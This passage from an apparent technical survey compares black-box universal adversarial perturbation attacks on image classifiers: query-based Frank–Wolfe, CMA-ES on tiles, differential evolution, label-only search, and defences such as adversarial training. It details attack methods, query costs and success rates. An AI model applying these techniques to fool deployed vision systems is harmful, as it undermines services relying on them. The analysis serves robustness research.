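| ZOFWSGD | 3,920 | 2.6 million |

On both datasets, ZSFW-DVR had the highest ASR for a given number of queries, with AccSZOFW a close second on MNIST. ZOFWSGD improved quickly at first on both datasets and then stalled, which Ye and colleagues attribute to noise. They report the success rates only as curves, but the plot axes give a rough range. The success-rate axis ends at 40% for MNIST, with up to 500 million queries, and runs from 75% to 78% for CIFAR-10, with ten billion queries.

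These results are modest for such large budgets. On MNIST the ASR could reach 100% because the images all belong to one class, and the rate is probably low because w can hardly change black pixels. On CIFAR-10, the best rate is about 12 points below the roughly 90% that would result if the classifier gave every image the same label.

The lead on CIFAR-10 is small too. If all four curves lie within the plotted range, they differ by about three points, or 1,400 images. Ye and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we can't tell whether another random draw of images and directions would change the order. The plotted range also leaves out the rise from zero to 75%, where speed would matter most to an attacker with a limited budget.

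### Competitors and tuning

Ye and colleagues compared ZSFW-DVR with the coordinate version of AccSZOFW, which may not have been the strongest baseline available. Huang and colleagues had already found that random directions lowered the loss faster per query in their own universal attacks. A comparison with the random-direction version would have shown whether ZSFW-DVR performs better because of its refresh rule or only because it avoids coordinate passes.

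A result outside image attacks supports this concern. In a classification task with outliers in the training data, ZSFW-DVR did slightly worse than AccSZOFW on RCV1, a text dataset with 47,236 features. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra factor of √d. However, ZSFW-DVR did better on another text dataset with 20,958 features, so the dimension alone doesn't decide the ranking.

Noisy directions could explain why ZOFWSGD stalled early, but so could its fixed step size. In the attacks, Ye and colleagues used a fixed learning rate, which for Frank–Wolfe is the step size γ. With a fixed γ, noise also keeps w short, so ZOFWSGD may not have used its full budget. The paper doesn't give the final lengths of w.

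The plots also leave out the queries used to tune each method's learning rate. On CIFAR-10, trying five rates for full-length runs would take 50 billion queries.

The comparison also has no white-box attack, so a success rate of 78% could be close to the best possible at r = 5 or far below it. Running a white-box attack on the same loss with the same limit on w would show how much of the gap to 100% comes from the budget and how much from the search.

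### Which images the attack used

Ye and colleagues don't say whether their images come from the training or test sets. The 1,131 correctly classified MNIST images of the digit 1 are almost certainly test images, because the test set contains 1,135 images of that digit and the training set 6,742. Most of the 45,628 CIFAR-10 images must be training images, because the test set has only 10,000. The total of 45,628 is 91.26% of the training set's 50,000 images, which matches the stated accuracy of 91.3%, so that figure is probably the accuracy on the training images. The accuracy on unseen images could be lower.

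The attack had no held-out set. For CIFAR-10 this probably changes the success rates little, because w has only 3,072 entries to fit to 45,628 images, and the 2017 perturbations, crafted on 10,000 images, lost at most 2.4 points on held-out images under the ℓ2 budget. But a loss of that size is comparable to the spread between the methods, so their order could change on new images. Checking this would have taken 10,000 queries per method, a millionth of the plotted query budget.

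The MNIST result is harder to generalize to other digits, because the search used only 1s. It is still a better test than the ten-image attacks, because a vector that works on hundreds of handwritten 1s has to cope with far more variation in slant and thickness. *Faster Gradient-Free Proximal Stochastic Methods for Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (2019) attacked ten MNIST images of one class, on a network that also had 99.4% accuracy.

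### Queries per image

Ten billion queries for 45,628 images is about 219,000 per image. AutoZOOM's targeted attacks on single CIFAR-10 images took an average of 259 queries to first succeed. At that rate, attacking every image separately would take about 12 million queries, roughly 850 times fewer.

The two attacks targeted different networks and had different limits on perturbation size, so the ratio is only a rough guide. ZSFW-DVR may also have neared its final success rate long before the run ended. If an attacker used all ten billion queries, the universal perturbation would have to be applied to about 39 million images before the attack used fewer queries in total than AutoZOOM. At a thousand queries per second, the search would take 116 days.

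## Evolutionary search and label-only attacks

The query-based attacks in the last few sections estimate a slope from small differences between loss values, but an evolutionary search doesn't need one. The attacker tries a set of candidate perturbations, called a population, ranks them by how well they fool the classifier, and builds new candidates from the best ones. Only the ranking matters, so the loss doesn't have to be smooth. The attacker can also rank candidates by the number of images they fool, which requires only the classifier's predicted labels, not its scores.

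### CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws its candidates from a Gaussian cloud. The cloud has a centre, a step size that sets its overall width, and a covariance matrix that sets how far it stretches in each direction. Each round, or generation, has six steps:

1. Draw a population of candidates from the cloud.
2. Query the classifier and compute the loss for each candidate.
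3. Sort the candidates from best to worst.
4. Move the centre to a weighted average of the best half, with more weight on the better ones.
5. Adjust the step size. If the centre's recent moves point the same way, widen the cloud. If they cancel out, shrink it.
6. Reshape the cloud. Stretch it along the centre's recent moves and towards the good candidates, and squeeze it in the directions of the bad ones.

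For example, take a perturbation with only two entries and a cloud centred on (0, 0). The attacker wants a high loss.

| Candidate | Loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 3.0 | 1 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 2.0 | 2 |
| (−0.4, −1) | 1.0 | 3 |
| (−1, 0.2) | 0.5 | 4 |

With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the best two, the centre moves to (0.93, 0.13). These two agree in the first entry and differ in the second, so the cloud also gets longer along the first axis. If the top loss had been 300 instead of 3, the centre would have moved to the same point. One extreme measurement therefore can't move the search far in the wrong direction, as it could with a gradient estimate.

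The covariance matrix also limits CMA-ES to small problems. It has 1,225 distinct entries for 49 numbers and 4.7 million for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the attacker has to learn all of them from rankings.

### Tiling

In their 2021 attacks, Willmott and colleagues searched for a small tile and repeated it across the image. Their MNIST tile has 7 × 7 pixels, so the search covers 49 values, and the tile repeats 16 times across the image. Their CIFAR-10 tile has 4 × 4 pixels in three colours, which makes 48 values, and it repeats 64 times. ZOO and AutoZOOM also search for a small pattern, but they enlarge it to the size of the image, which gives smooth blobs instead of a fine repeating texture.

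A tiled pattern can't target a particular place in the picture. This matters little for a universal perturbation, because objects are in different places in different photographs and a convolutional network responds to a texture in much the same way wherever it appears. The tile still has to be large enough to hold a useful texture. On ImageNet, the best tile for the CMA-ES attack had 27 entries, while a gradient-based attack with twice the queries did best with 192.

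Tiling also works under an ℓ2 budget. Repeating a tile 64 times multiplies its ℓ2 norm by 8, so a limit of 2.5 on the whole CIFAR-10 perturbation becomes a limit of 0.31 on the tile.

### One or two queries per image

Most black-box attacks send thousands of near-copies of the same image, which a defender can detect. Willmott and colleagues therefore limited their attack to one or two queries per image.

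With one query, they ran CMA-ES with a population of 150, about ten times the default for this number of entries, and tested each candidate on a single fresh image. They maximised the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the true class, so the attack is score-based even though CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates.

The attack estimated a gradient along directions that were low-frequency wave patterns. For each direction, it took ten new images, queried the classifier twice on each, with the current perturbation shifted one way and then the other along that direction, and averaged the slopes. It then averaged this gradient estimate with earlier ones and updated the perturbation using the sign of the result.

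The budgets were ℓ∞ caps, which allow an ℓ2 norm of up to 8.4 on MNIST and 3.5 on CIFAR-10. The rates below are medians of five runs on held-out images.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ cap | Images queried | One query each | Two queries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 500 | 15.1% | 88.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1,000 | 49.9% | 89.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 60,000 | 83.6% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 50,000 | 74.1% | 75.9% |

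The one-query attack starts slowly because 500 images are enough for only three generations. Its signal is also noisier because it tests each candidate on a different image, so a poor candidate can score well if its image was easy to fool. The two-query attack takes both measurements on the same image, so the image's difficulty cancels when the attacker subtracts them. This cancellation matters more than the extra queries. After 1,000 queries, the two-query attack had used 500 images and reached 88.7%, while the one-query attack had used 1,000 images and reached 49.9%. With 50,000 images, the noise largely averages out and the two attacks perform almost equally well.

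The one-query algorithm also discards useful information by returning only the candidate with the highest loss in the last generation. That candidate may again have ranked first because its image was easy. The centre of the cloud would probably be a safer choice because it averages many candidates.

The CIFAR-10 rates look remarkable beside those of the variance-reduced Frank–Wolfe attack of Ye and colleagues, which reached at most 78% with a budget of ten billion queries. Willmott and colleagues' two-query attack reached 75.9% with 100,000 queries. The networks differ and the ℓ∞ cap allows a somewhat longer perturbation, but this is unlikely to explain a 100,000-fold difference in queries. Searching over 48 numbers instead of 3,072 probably explains much more of the difference.

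On ImageNet, with a cap of 12.75/255 and 40,000 images, the two-query attack succeeded on 64% to 77% of held-out images for four networks and on 46% for Inception v3. The one-query attack reached 61% to 72% on the same four and 22% on Inception v3.

The query limit applies to a single run. Willmott and colleagues chose their settings by grid search. An attacker who did the same against the target would need new images for every run to stay within the limit.

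### Targeted results

Targeted attacks were much harder. Willmott and colleagues tried each of the ten classes as the target, took the median of five runs per class, and averaged the ten medians. On CIFAR-10, the one-query attack sent 28.3% of held-out images to the target class and the two-query attack sent 51.9%. On MNIST, the one-query attack failed and the two-query attack reached 66.8%.

Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the target class. The two-query attack made the classifier label every MNIST image an 8 but only 1.9% of them a 1, perhaps because a perturbation can add grey strokes to a digit more easily than it can hide the white ones. On CIFAR-10, the one-query attack made the classifier label 71% of images "bird". For airplane, automobile, cat and horse, its success rate was below the 10% that random guessing would give.

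Small tiles generally failed here, so the team searched over patterns as large as the image. But the supplement lists the 4 × 4 tile for the one-query attack on CIFAR-10. If that entry is correct, the tile may explain part of the gap between the two attacks.

The targeted loss is the target class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so the attacker can craft the perturbation using unlabelled images. The MNIST experiments added almost 700,000 images from an extended set of handwritten characters.

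For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two-query attack took four million queries per target and succeeded on 44% to 52% of images for three targets. The one-query attack took 40 million queries and reached 21% on the only target tried. The abstract gives 66% success for two queries on ImageNet, which matches the MNIST average but none of the detailed ImageNet results.

### Not the first black-box universal attack

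Universal black-box attacks existed by 2018, about three years before Willmott and colleagues presented theirs as the first to work entirely in a black-box fashion. That year, Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues tested ZO-SVRG by using score queries to craft a shared perturbation for ten MNIST images. Hogan and Kailkhura, also in 2018, crafted universal perturbations for CIFAR-10 from predicted labels alone, a stricter form of black-box access. Willmott and colleagues can fairly claim to be first only in limiting the attack to one or two queries per image.

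### Differential evolution and genetic algorithms

*A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (Ghosh, Mullick and colleagues, 2020) uses differential evolution, which does not update a sampling distribution. For each candidate perturbation, the algorithm picks three others, a, b and c, and forms a + F(b − c), where F is 0.5 or 2. Sometimes it uses the best candidate so far in place of a. It then averages the result with the original candidate and replaces the original if the new one changes the labels of at least as many images. Counting these changes requires only predicted labels.

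The DEceit method can limit the number of pixels it changes. When it could change any pixel by up to 10 grey levels, it changed the labels of a median of 83% to 85% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on three networks, over 11 runs. When it could change only ten pixels, by up to 128 grey levels, the fooling rate was 44% to 47%.

Ghosh and colleagues don't report the number of queries, but their settings of 50 candidates, 50 iterations and 20,000 images per evaluation come to about 51 million queries per run, including those used to evaluate the starting population.

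The 85% on GoogLeNet is surprising and deserves an independent check. It is higher than the 78% that Ghosh and colleagues list for the 2017 white-box algorithm, although DEceit tests only 2,500 new candidates in a space of 150,528 pixel values. Each new candidate is a combination of old ones, so the search can't leave the space spanned by its 50 random starting patterns, except where it redraws out-of-range entries at random.

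In their ten-pixel comparison, standard differential evolution beat both CMA-ES and a genetic algorithm. The success of CMA-ES on tiles is consistent with this. Both searches are over 50 numbers, but with ten pixels, 20 of those are row and column positions, which must be whole numbers. CMA-ES samples from a Gaussian distribution, which suits them badly.

A genetic algorithm makes each new candidate, or child, by taking every entry from one of two parents at random, then changes a few entries to random values. *Deep Learning Security Breach by Evolutionary Universal Perturbation Attack (EUPA)* (2024) applied one with whole-number pixel changes to GoogLeNet and maximised misclassification within a limit on visibility. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, switched to continuous values and a penalty on the norm:

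fitness = misclassification rate − λ · max(0, ‖δ‖₂ − ε).

The penalty is zero while the norm stays below ε, which shrinks from 85 to 35 over 64 generations. Wang and colleagues also stopped copying the best candidate into the next generation, because a large random pattern from the first generation had remained the best candidate and kept smaller ones from replacing it.

All their experiments use ImageNet. The perturbation's ℓ2 norm fell from about 110 to about 40, and GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 40.6%. The same perturbation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 30.9% and a vision transformer's from 81.1% to 58.2%, although the search had queried only GoogLeNet. Wang and colleagues report that the 2024 method lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6% after 1,408 generations, with a mean squared pixel change of 394. The new method's mean squared change was below 50, so the typical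 change per pixel value fell from about 20 grey levels to at most 7.

A norm of 40 is probably measured after the usual ImageNet scaling, which divides pixel values by about 0.23. That would make it about 9 on the unit scale, slightly more than the 7.8 of the 2017 experiments. At 7.8, the 2017 white-box attack changed 82% of GoogLeNet's labels. The 2026 figures imply that the evolutionary attack fooled at least 42% of the images GoogLeNet had classified correctly, which still leaves a wide gap between the two attacks.

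Wang and colleagues don't report how many queries their attack uses. With 50 candidates, 64 generations and 64 images per batch, a run would take about 205,000, which is low. But in their example run, the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% to 54.7% between the first and last generation. GoogLeNet misclassifies about 30% of images without any perturbation, and the large random patterns of the first generation account for most of the remaining errors. The search mainly made the noise smaller while keeping its effect.

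### Labels only: measuring a distance

With label-only access, the loss on one image is a step function because the label changes only when the image crosses the decision boundary. A finite difference of this loss is therefore usually zero.

Hogan and Kailkhura replace the step with a distance. They fix a direction θ and ask how far they have to move all the images along it before the classifier gets every one of them wrong:

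h(θ) = the smallest length v > 0 at which k(xᵢ + vθ/‖θ‖) ≠ yᵢ for all i.

A small turn of θ usually changes this distance only slightly, so the attacker can estimate its gradient by finite differences and turn θ to reduce the distance. The attack therefore minimises the length of the perturbation without setting a budget in advance.

To find the distance, the attacker starts from the length v that worked for the previous direction. If any image is still classified correctly, they raise v by 1% at a time until none is. If all are misclassified, they lower v by 1% at a time until one is classified correctly. They then have two neighbouring lengths, only one of which fools every image, and they repeatedly halve the gap between them until it is small enough.

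Suppose there are 100 images, the old length is 2, the new length is within 1% of it, and the attacker wants to find the new length to within 0.0001. Testing two lengths narrows the answer to an interval of width 0.02, and eight halvings shrink that interval to about 0.00008. Testing these ten lengths on 100 images takes up to 1,000 queries. Estimating the slope along one random direction requires two distances, so it takes up to 2,000 queries, compared with 200 for a score-based central difference. The tolerance can't be much looser, because the attacker is measuring the small difference in distance between two nearly identical directions.

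The all-images version proved hard to minimise. One stubborn image sets the distance for the whole set, and for a linear classifier with images from every class no length works at all. Hogan and Kailkhura therefore tried two variants. The norm version finds a separate distance for each image and minimises the p-norm of the list. The proportion version looks for the shortest length that fools a chosen share of the images. Here is how the three versions judge two directions for five images:

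| | Distance for each image | All images | Norm (p = 2) | 80% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 1, 2, 2, 3, 12 | 12 | 12.7 | 3 |
| Direction B | 5, 6, 6, 7, 9 | 9 | 15.1 | 7 |

The all-images version picks B, although A fools four of the five images at length 3. The other two versions pick A. As p grows, the norm approaches the largest distance in the list, so a high p has the same problem as the all-images version.

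All three versions rely on an image staying misclassified once it has crossed the boundary. If it crosses back further out, the halving may settle on a length that isn't the shortest.

Hogan and Kailkhura's CIFAR-10 attack had a high success rate at small distortion in the norm version and reached 100% at larger distortion. They report neither the number of queries nor the number of images used to craft the perturbation, so the attack is hard to compare with later ones.

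*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reduces the number of queries the distance method needs. The attacker tests the new direction at the old distance, and if the classifier is wrong there, the new distance is shorter. One query therefore gives the sign of the change, while measuring the distance takes tens. On single images, this cut the total number of queries by a factor of five to ten. The same test would work for the proportion version, at one query per crafting image and direction.

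### Labels only: counting images

The other way to get a smooth signal from labels is to use many images. If the distances of 1,000 images from their boundaries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a step of 0.01 changes about ten labels. With ten images, a label would change only about once every ten steps. A universal attack is better suited to label-only access than an attack on one image because it has to query many images anyway.

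In *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020), Wu, Zhou and colleagues use this signal directly. At each step, their algorithm, DUAttack, picks a diagonal line of pixels at a random offset, adds it to one copy of the perturbation, subtracts it from another, and rescales both to a fixed ℓ2 norm. It keeps the copy that fools more images. A momentum term carries over earlier changes. The perturbation becomes a pattern of diagonal stripes, which they chose because the first layers of convolutional networks respond strongly to stripes. They describe DUAttack as the first decision-based universal attack, but Hogan and Kailkhura's came two years earlier.

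On MNIST, they attacked a model hosted on Microsoft's Azure service, using 500 images to craft the perturbation. It had an ℓ2 norm of 4.73 and fooled the model on 83.1% of 10,000 images. With the same 500 images, an efficient variant of CMA-ES reached 68.4% at a norm of 4.79, and random sampling reached 44.9% at 5.09. The CMA-ES variant searched without tiles, so this result is weak evidence about the tiled attack of Willmott and colleagues. If each of the 500 iterations covered all 500 images twice, the attack took 500,000 queries.

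On CIFAR-10, DUAttack fooled the VGG-16 network on 92.0% of test images with a perturbation of norm 13.23, but the paper doesn't give the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this norm is equivalent to changing each value by about 61 grey levels, which would be plainly visible. If Wu and colleagues measured the norm after dividing pixel values by about 0.25, the change is about 15 grey levels.

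Decision-BADGE (Yu, Jeon and Hwang, 2023) returns to finite differences, using the classifier's accuracy on a batch of images as the loss. Each step takes one central difference along a vector of random signs, with 256 images on each side. The size of the difference sets the step length, and an Adam-style rule smooths it. Yu and colleagues prove that their loss is convex, but only as a function of the label vectors, which doesn't make the search over perturbations easier.

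A label-only attack needs batches large enough for labels to change. With about 200,000 updates each, batches of one image gave a success rate of 21.0% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, batches of 32 gave 83.4%, and batches of 64 gave 87.0%. Batches of 256 gave 87.7% but used four times as many queries as batches of 64. With enough queries, labels alone work almost as well as scores, reaching 87.2% compared with 88.2% for the best score-based loss.

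Yu and colleagues ran most of their tests under an ℓ∞ cap but also ran the attack under ℓ2 limits. They crafted the perturbations on the training set and measured the share of validation images whose predicted label changed.

| ℓ2 norm, 0–255 scale | ℓ2 norm, unit scale | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.78 | 53.6% |
| 300 | 1.18 | 74.8% |
| 400 | 1.57 | 83.7% |
| 500 | 1.96 | 87.5% |
| 600 | 2.35 | 88.5% |

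This is the clearest ℓ2 curve for any label-only universal attack discussed here, and it casts doubt on the Frank–Wolfe result of Ye and colleagues, who also attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but had access to its scores. The main runs of Decision-BADGE made 156,000 updates, or about 80 million queries, which is less than a hundredth of Ye and colleagues' query budget. The two networks were trained differently, and the limit on the arctanh variable may keep the pixel changes well below their upper bound of 2.5. Even so, the lower Frank–Wolfe success rate probably wasn't due to too small a budget.

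Label-only work since then has mostly returned to attacking single images. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to the search for the direction with the shortest ℓ2 distance, and reports using fewer queries than 13 other methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The *MLA-CoE* paper (2026), which presents an evolutionary attack on classifiers that give an image several labels, still lists high query counts and slow convergence among the weaknesses of earlier evolutionary attacks.

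A universal perturbation can also serve as the starting point for a single-image attack. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), the attacker crafts the perturbation on a substitute model, then starts a label-only attack from it. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ cap of 16/255, this cut the average number of queries per image from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12.

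## Comparison attacks and defended classifiers

An attack's success rate depends on the classifier, the budget and the search. Three comparison attacks on the same network help separate these influences: random noise, an attack with exact gradients, and a perturbation crafted on a different network.

### Random noise of equal length

Random noise requires no search, so its success rate measures how often a perturbation of a given ℓ2 norm fools the classifier by size alone. If a crafted perturbation fools no more images than noise of the same norm, the search queries gave no improvement.

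In the 2017 experiments, random noise fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images, compared with about 85% for the universal perturbation. For small images, a rough estimate is that noise needs a norm of about √d times an image's distance to the decision boundary. In the ZOO tests, the white-box attack fooled the classifier on every image with an average ℓ2 change of 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 1.48 on MNIST, so noise would need a norm of about 10 on CIFAR-10 and 41 on MNIST. The perturbations in Ye and colleagues' attack have norms of at most 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on MNIST, so noise of that size should fool the classifier on very few images.

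The estimate cannot replace a measurement. When Wu and colleagues attacked an MNIST model on Azure, their random-sampling baseline fooled it on 44.9% of images at a norm of 5.09. If the baseline kept the best of many samples, it was itself a crude attack, but the model may also have been unusually fragile. The VGG-19 network that Zhang and colleagues studied was much less sensitive. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a photograph, the new logits had a correlation of 0.91 with the original ones. This noise has a norm of about 39 on a 224 × 224 image, five times the 2017 budget.

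The random-noise baseline should have the same form as the attack. For a tiled attack, it is a random tile repeated across the image, because a network may react more strongly to a regular texture than to independent pixel noise. For the tanh form, it is a random w rescaled to length r. The baseline's results should be averaged over many draws, because picking the best of 100 is already a search.

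### Exact gradients at the same budget

The success rate of a white-box universal attack on the same network roughly indicates the best rate the budget allows. If the query-based attack reaches 78%, more queries can gain little when the white-box rate is 80%, but the search still has room to improve when that rate is 95%.

In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) ran such an attack on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet with 95.2% accuracy. They used mini-batch gradient steps to raise the average cross-entropy loss, and capped each image's loss so that no single image could dominate. They limited the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm to 8/255, which allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.7. They crafted the perturbations on 5,000 training images and tested them on unseen ones. The last column gives the lowest ASR consistent with the two accuracies.

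| Update rule | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 42.6% | at least 55% |
| Projected sign steps (PGD) | 13.8% | at least 85% |
| Adam | 13.3% | at least 86% |
| Gradient steps with momentum | 13.1% | at least 86% |

Changing only the update rule changed the success rate by 30 percentage points, so a query-based attack that matches a white-box attack may only have matched a badly tuned one. A fair comparison uses the best of several white-box attacks.

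Decision-BADGE did about as well at a similar ℓ2 norm, using only predicted labels. The networks and success measures differ, but lacking gradients seems to matter little on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can make tens of millions of queries.

The white-box perturbations that Shafahi and colleagues display took 160 steps with 128 images each, or 20,480 image gradients. An attacker could estimate these gradients with central differences along all 3,072 coordinates for about 126 million queries, roughly an eightieth of the ten billion that Ye and colleagues used for their Frank–Wolfe attack. If the white-box method works as well on a ResNet-18, central differences would have beaten the variance-reduced attack's best result of 78%.

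The gap looks wider for targeted attacks. The white-box perturbation that Sun and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 moved 93.3% of images into the target class, compared with 51.9% for Willmott and colleagues' two-query attack, though the two budgets may differ.

### A perturbation from another network

An attacker can train their own network, craft a perturbation on it, and use that perturbation against the target without any queries. If a query-based attack succeeds more often than this one, the difference comes from what the queries revealed about the target itself, rather than from weaknesses shared by networks trained on similar images.

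The strength of the comparison depends on the substitute. Kühne and Tödtli (2020), in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the 2017 transfer experiment on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ cap of 10 grey levels. Their perturbations fooled the network they came from on 54% to 90% of images and the other networks on 16% to 60%. On VGG-19, a perturbation from the closely related VGG-16 succeeded on 52% of images and one from Inception on 16%, compared with 73% and 40% in 2017. Most of the other rates were also lower than in 2017, possibly because Kühne and Tödtli had to guess several settings that the original paper did not document.

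They also crafted one perturbation on Inception and VGG-16 together, switching networks after each image. It fooled a third network, ResNet-152, on 41% of images, compared with 38% for a perturbation crafted on VGG-16 alone and 16% for one crafted on Inception alone. Averaging two finished perturbations did not help. A strong transfer baseline should therefore use several substitute networks, although the improvement here is small.

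For small images, the closest comparison is from the ZOO tests, where per-image attacks crafted on a copy of the target had success rates of 33% on MNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10. A shared perturbation may transfer better or worse.

### The ceiling from per-image attacks

A limit on every universal attack follows from the definitions. Take any δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r, and let F be the set of correctly classified images that it fools. For each image in F, δ is itself a perturbation of length at most r that makes the classifier wrong. An attacker who could choose the best perturbation for each image separately would therefore fool every image in F, and perhaps others too. Both success rates divide by the number of correctly classified images, so

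universal ASR ≤ per-image ASR at the same r.

Clipping doesn't affect the argument, because it never increases the ℓ2 norm of the pixel change. The argument also holds for the tanh form, with r/2 in place of r, although the pixel change then varies from image to image.

Robust accuracy, written ρ here, is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation of length at most r. If a is the ordinary accuracy, the per-image ASR is 1 − ρ/a. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, estimates ρ with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists its results as of July 2026. On the track for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the best model has an accuracy of 95.51% and a robust accuracy of 87.28%, so

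universal ASR ≤ 1 − 0.8728/0.9551 = 8.6%.

The model correctly classifies 9,551 of 10,000 test images, and AutoAttack fools it on 823 of those. The 20 models on this track average 91.79% clean accuracy and 76.36% accuracy under AutoAttack, which puts the ceiling on the success rate at about 17% of correctly classified images.

These ceilings are estimates, because AutoAttack may miss perturbations that exist. RobustBench warns of this and invites attacks tailored to particular models. The leading model deserves such a test, because part of its robustness gain could come from depriving AutoAttack of gradients. To produce that model, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) inserts an operator before each activation function of an adversarially trained network. The operator replaces every value close to its channel's average with that average, so its slope is zero for those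 values. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy from 84.97% to 87.28%. Without it, the ceiling would be about 11%. A universal perturbation of norm 0.5 that fooled more than 8.6% of the images would prove that AutoAttack had missed some perturbations.

A radius of 0.5 is also smaller than the budgets of universal attacks. Spread over 3,072 values, it is a root-mean-square change of 2.3 grey levels. The pixel changes of Ye and colleagues can have a norm five times as large, and the smallest perturbation in the Decision-BADGE tests has a norm of 0.78. Robust accuracy measured at 0.5 does not show how accurate a classifier is at those budgets.

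For undefended networks, the ceiling is too high to rule out much. In the ZOO tests on CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.18, so at most 36% of the images can need one longer than 0.5. The per-image ASR is therefore at least 64%, and probably close to 100%.

Even for defended networks, universal attacks may fall far below the ceiling set by per-image attacks. The 98 models on RobustBench's ℓ∞ track average 87.49% ordinary accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, which gives a ceiling of 39% on the success rate at a cap of 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues' universal attack at the same cap lowered the accuracy of a network trained on per-image perturbations only from 87.25% to 86.1%. In the extreme case of a two-class linear classifier, per-image attacks with a large enough budget always succeed, while a shared vector can flip only one class.

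### Ordinary and distilled targets

Many of the MNIST targets are small convolutional networks. A few layers slide small filters over the image, and further layers combine the results into ten scores. These networks classify about 99% of the digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues and Decision-BADGE both attack ResNet-18, which consists of blocks that add their input to their output. This makes deep networks easier to train. None of these networks has a defense against adversarial perturbations unless its owner adds one.

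The MNIST network attacked in *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* did have a defence. Defensive distillation, which dates from 2015, works in four steps:

1. Train a network whose softmax divides every logit by a temperature T, for example 100.
2. Label the training images with this network's full list of probabilities instead of a single class.
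3. Train a second network of the same design on these labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network.

The second network learns logits roughly T times as large as usual. With two classes, T = 100 and a probability of 0.95 for the true class, the logits have to differ by 100 × log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 294. Once T is back at 1, the wrong class has a probability of about e⁻²⁹⁴, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so an attack that follows it makes no progress.

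But the decision boundary is still close to the images. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 using differences between logits, which don't saturate, and succeeded on every image. Distillation had hidden the gradient from one kind of attack without making the classifier more robust.

The 2025 attack measures its progress by the difference between two log-probabilities, which equals the difference between the logits. As long as the classifier returns accurate log-probabilities, distillation doesn't obstruct the attack, and success against this network is no better evidence of the attack's strength than success against an ordinary one. If the classifier returned plain probabilities, distillation would obstruct a score-based attacker, who would see only ones and zeros, but it wouldn't affect a label-only attacker.

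Distillation may have made a high success rate easier to reach. The objective is the margin loss plus a penalty on the perturbation's size, with a fixed weight. If the margins are 100 times as large, the penalty has a hundredth of its usual weight relative to the margin loss, so it does less to keep the perturbation small. Results on a distilled network are therefore hard to compare with results on an ordinary network, even with identical settings.

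### Training against a shared perturbation

Adversarial training does move the boundary. It adds perturbations to the training images and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The usual version computes a new perturbation for every image at every step, which takes several extra gradient computations. Shafahi and colleagues instead train against one shared δ:

minimise over the weights the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/N) Σᵢ loss(xᵢ + δ).

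The maximum of an average is never more than the average of the separate maxima, so this is an easier target than per-image robustness. For each mini-batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Add the current δ to the images and update the weights to lower the loss.
2. Change every entry of δ by ε in the direction that raises the average loss.
3. Project δ back into the budget.

The same δ carries over from batch to batch, so it keeps improving without an inner loop. This takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Another variant updates the weights and δ at the same time and adds almost no computation. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results of Shafahi and colleagues against their strongest universal attack, with an ℓ∞ cap of 8/255.

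| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| One-step per-image perturbations | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Multi-step per-image perturbations (PGD) | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| One shared perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% |

The shared perturbation lowers ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 8 points for the multi-step method, and protects better against universal attacks. It is not designed to stop an attacker who can adapt the perturbation to each image.

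*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) refines universal adversarial training by keeping a separate perturbation for each class. This raised accuracy under universal attack by about three points, leaving it only 0.1 points below accuracy without the attack. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) tests groups of 1, 8 or 64 images that share a perturbation. Sharing among 64 gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than per-image training. An epoch took 189 seconds, the same as per-image training, while two earlier defences took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds.

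*Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) trains classifiers on perturbations, computed for each batch, that still work after small rotations and shifts of the image. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, this took 12 minutes and gave 90.1% accuracy, while standard adversarial training took 48 minutes and gave 83.5%. The matching attack had a success rate of 0.4% against the first network and 0.2% against the second.

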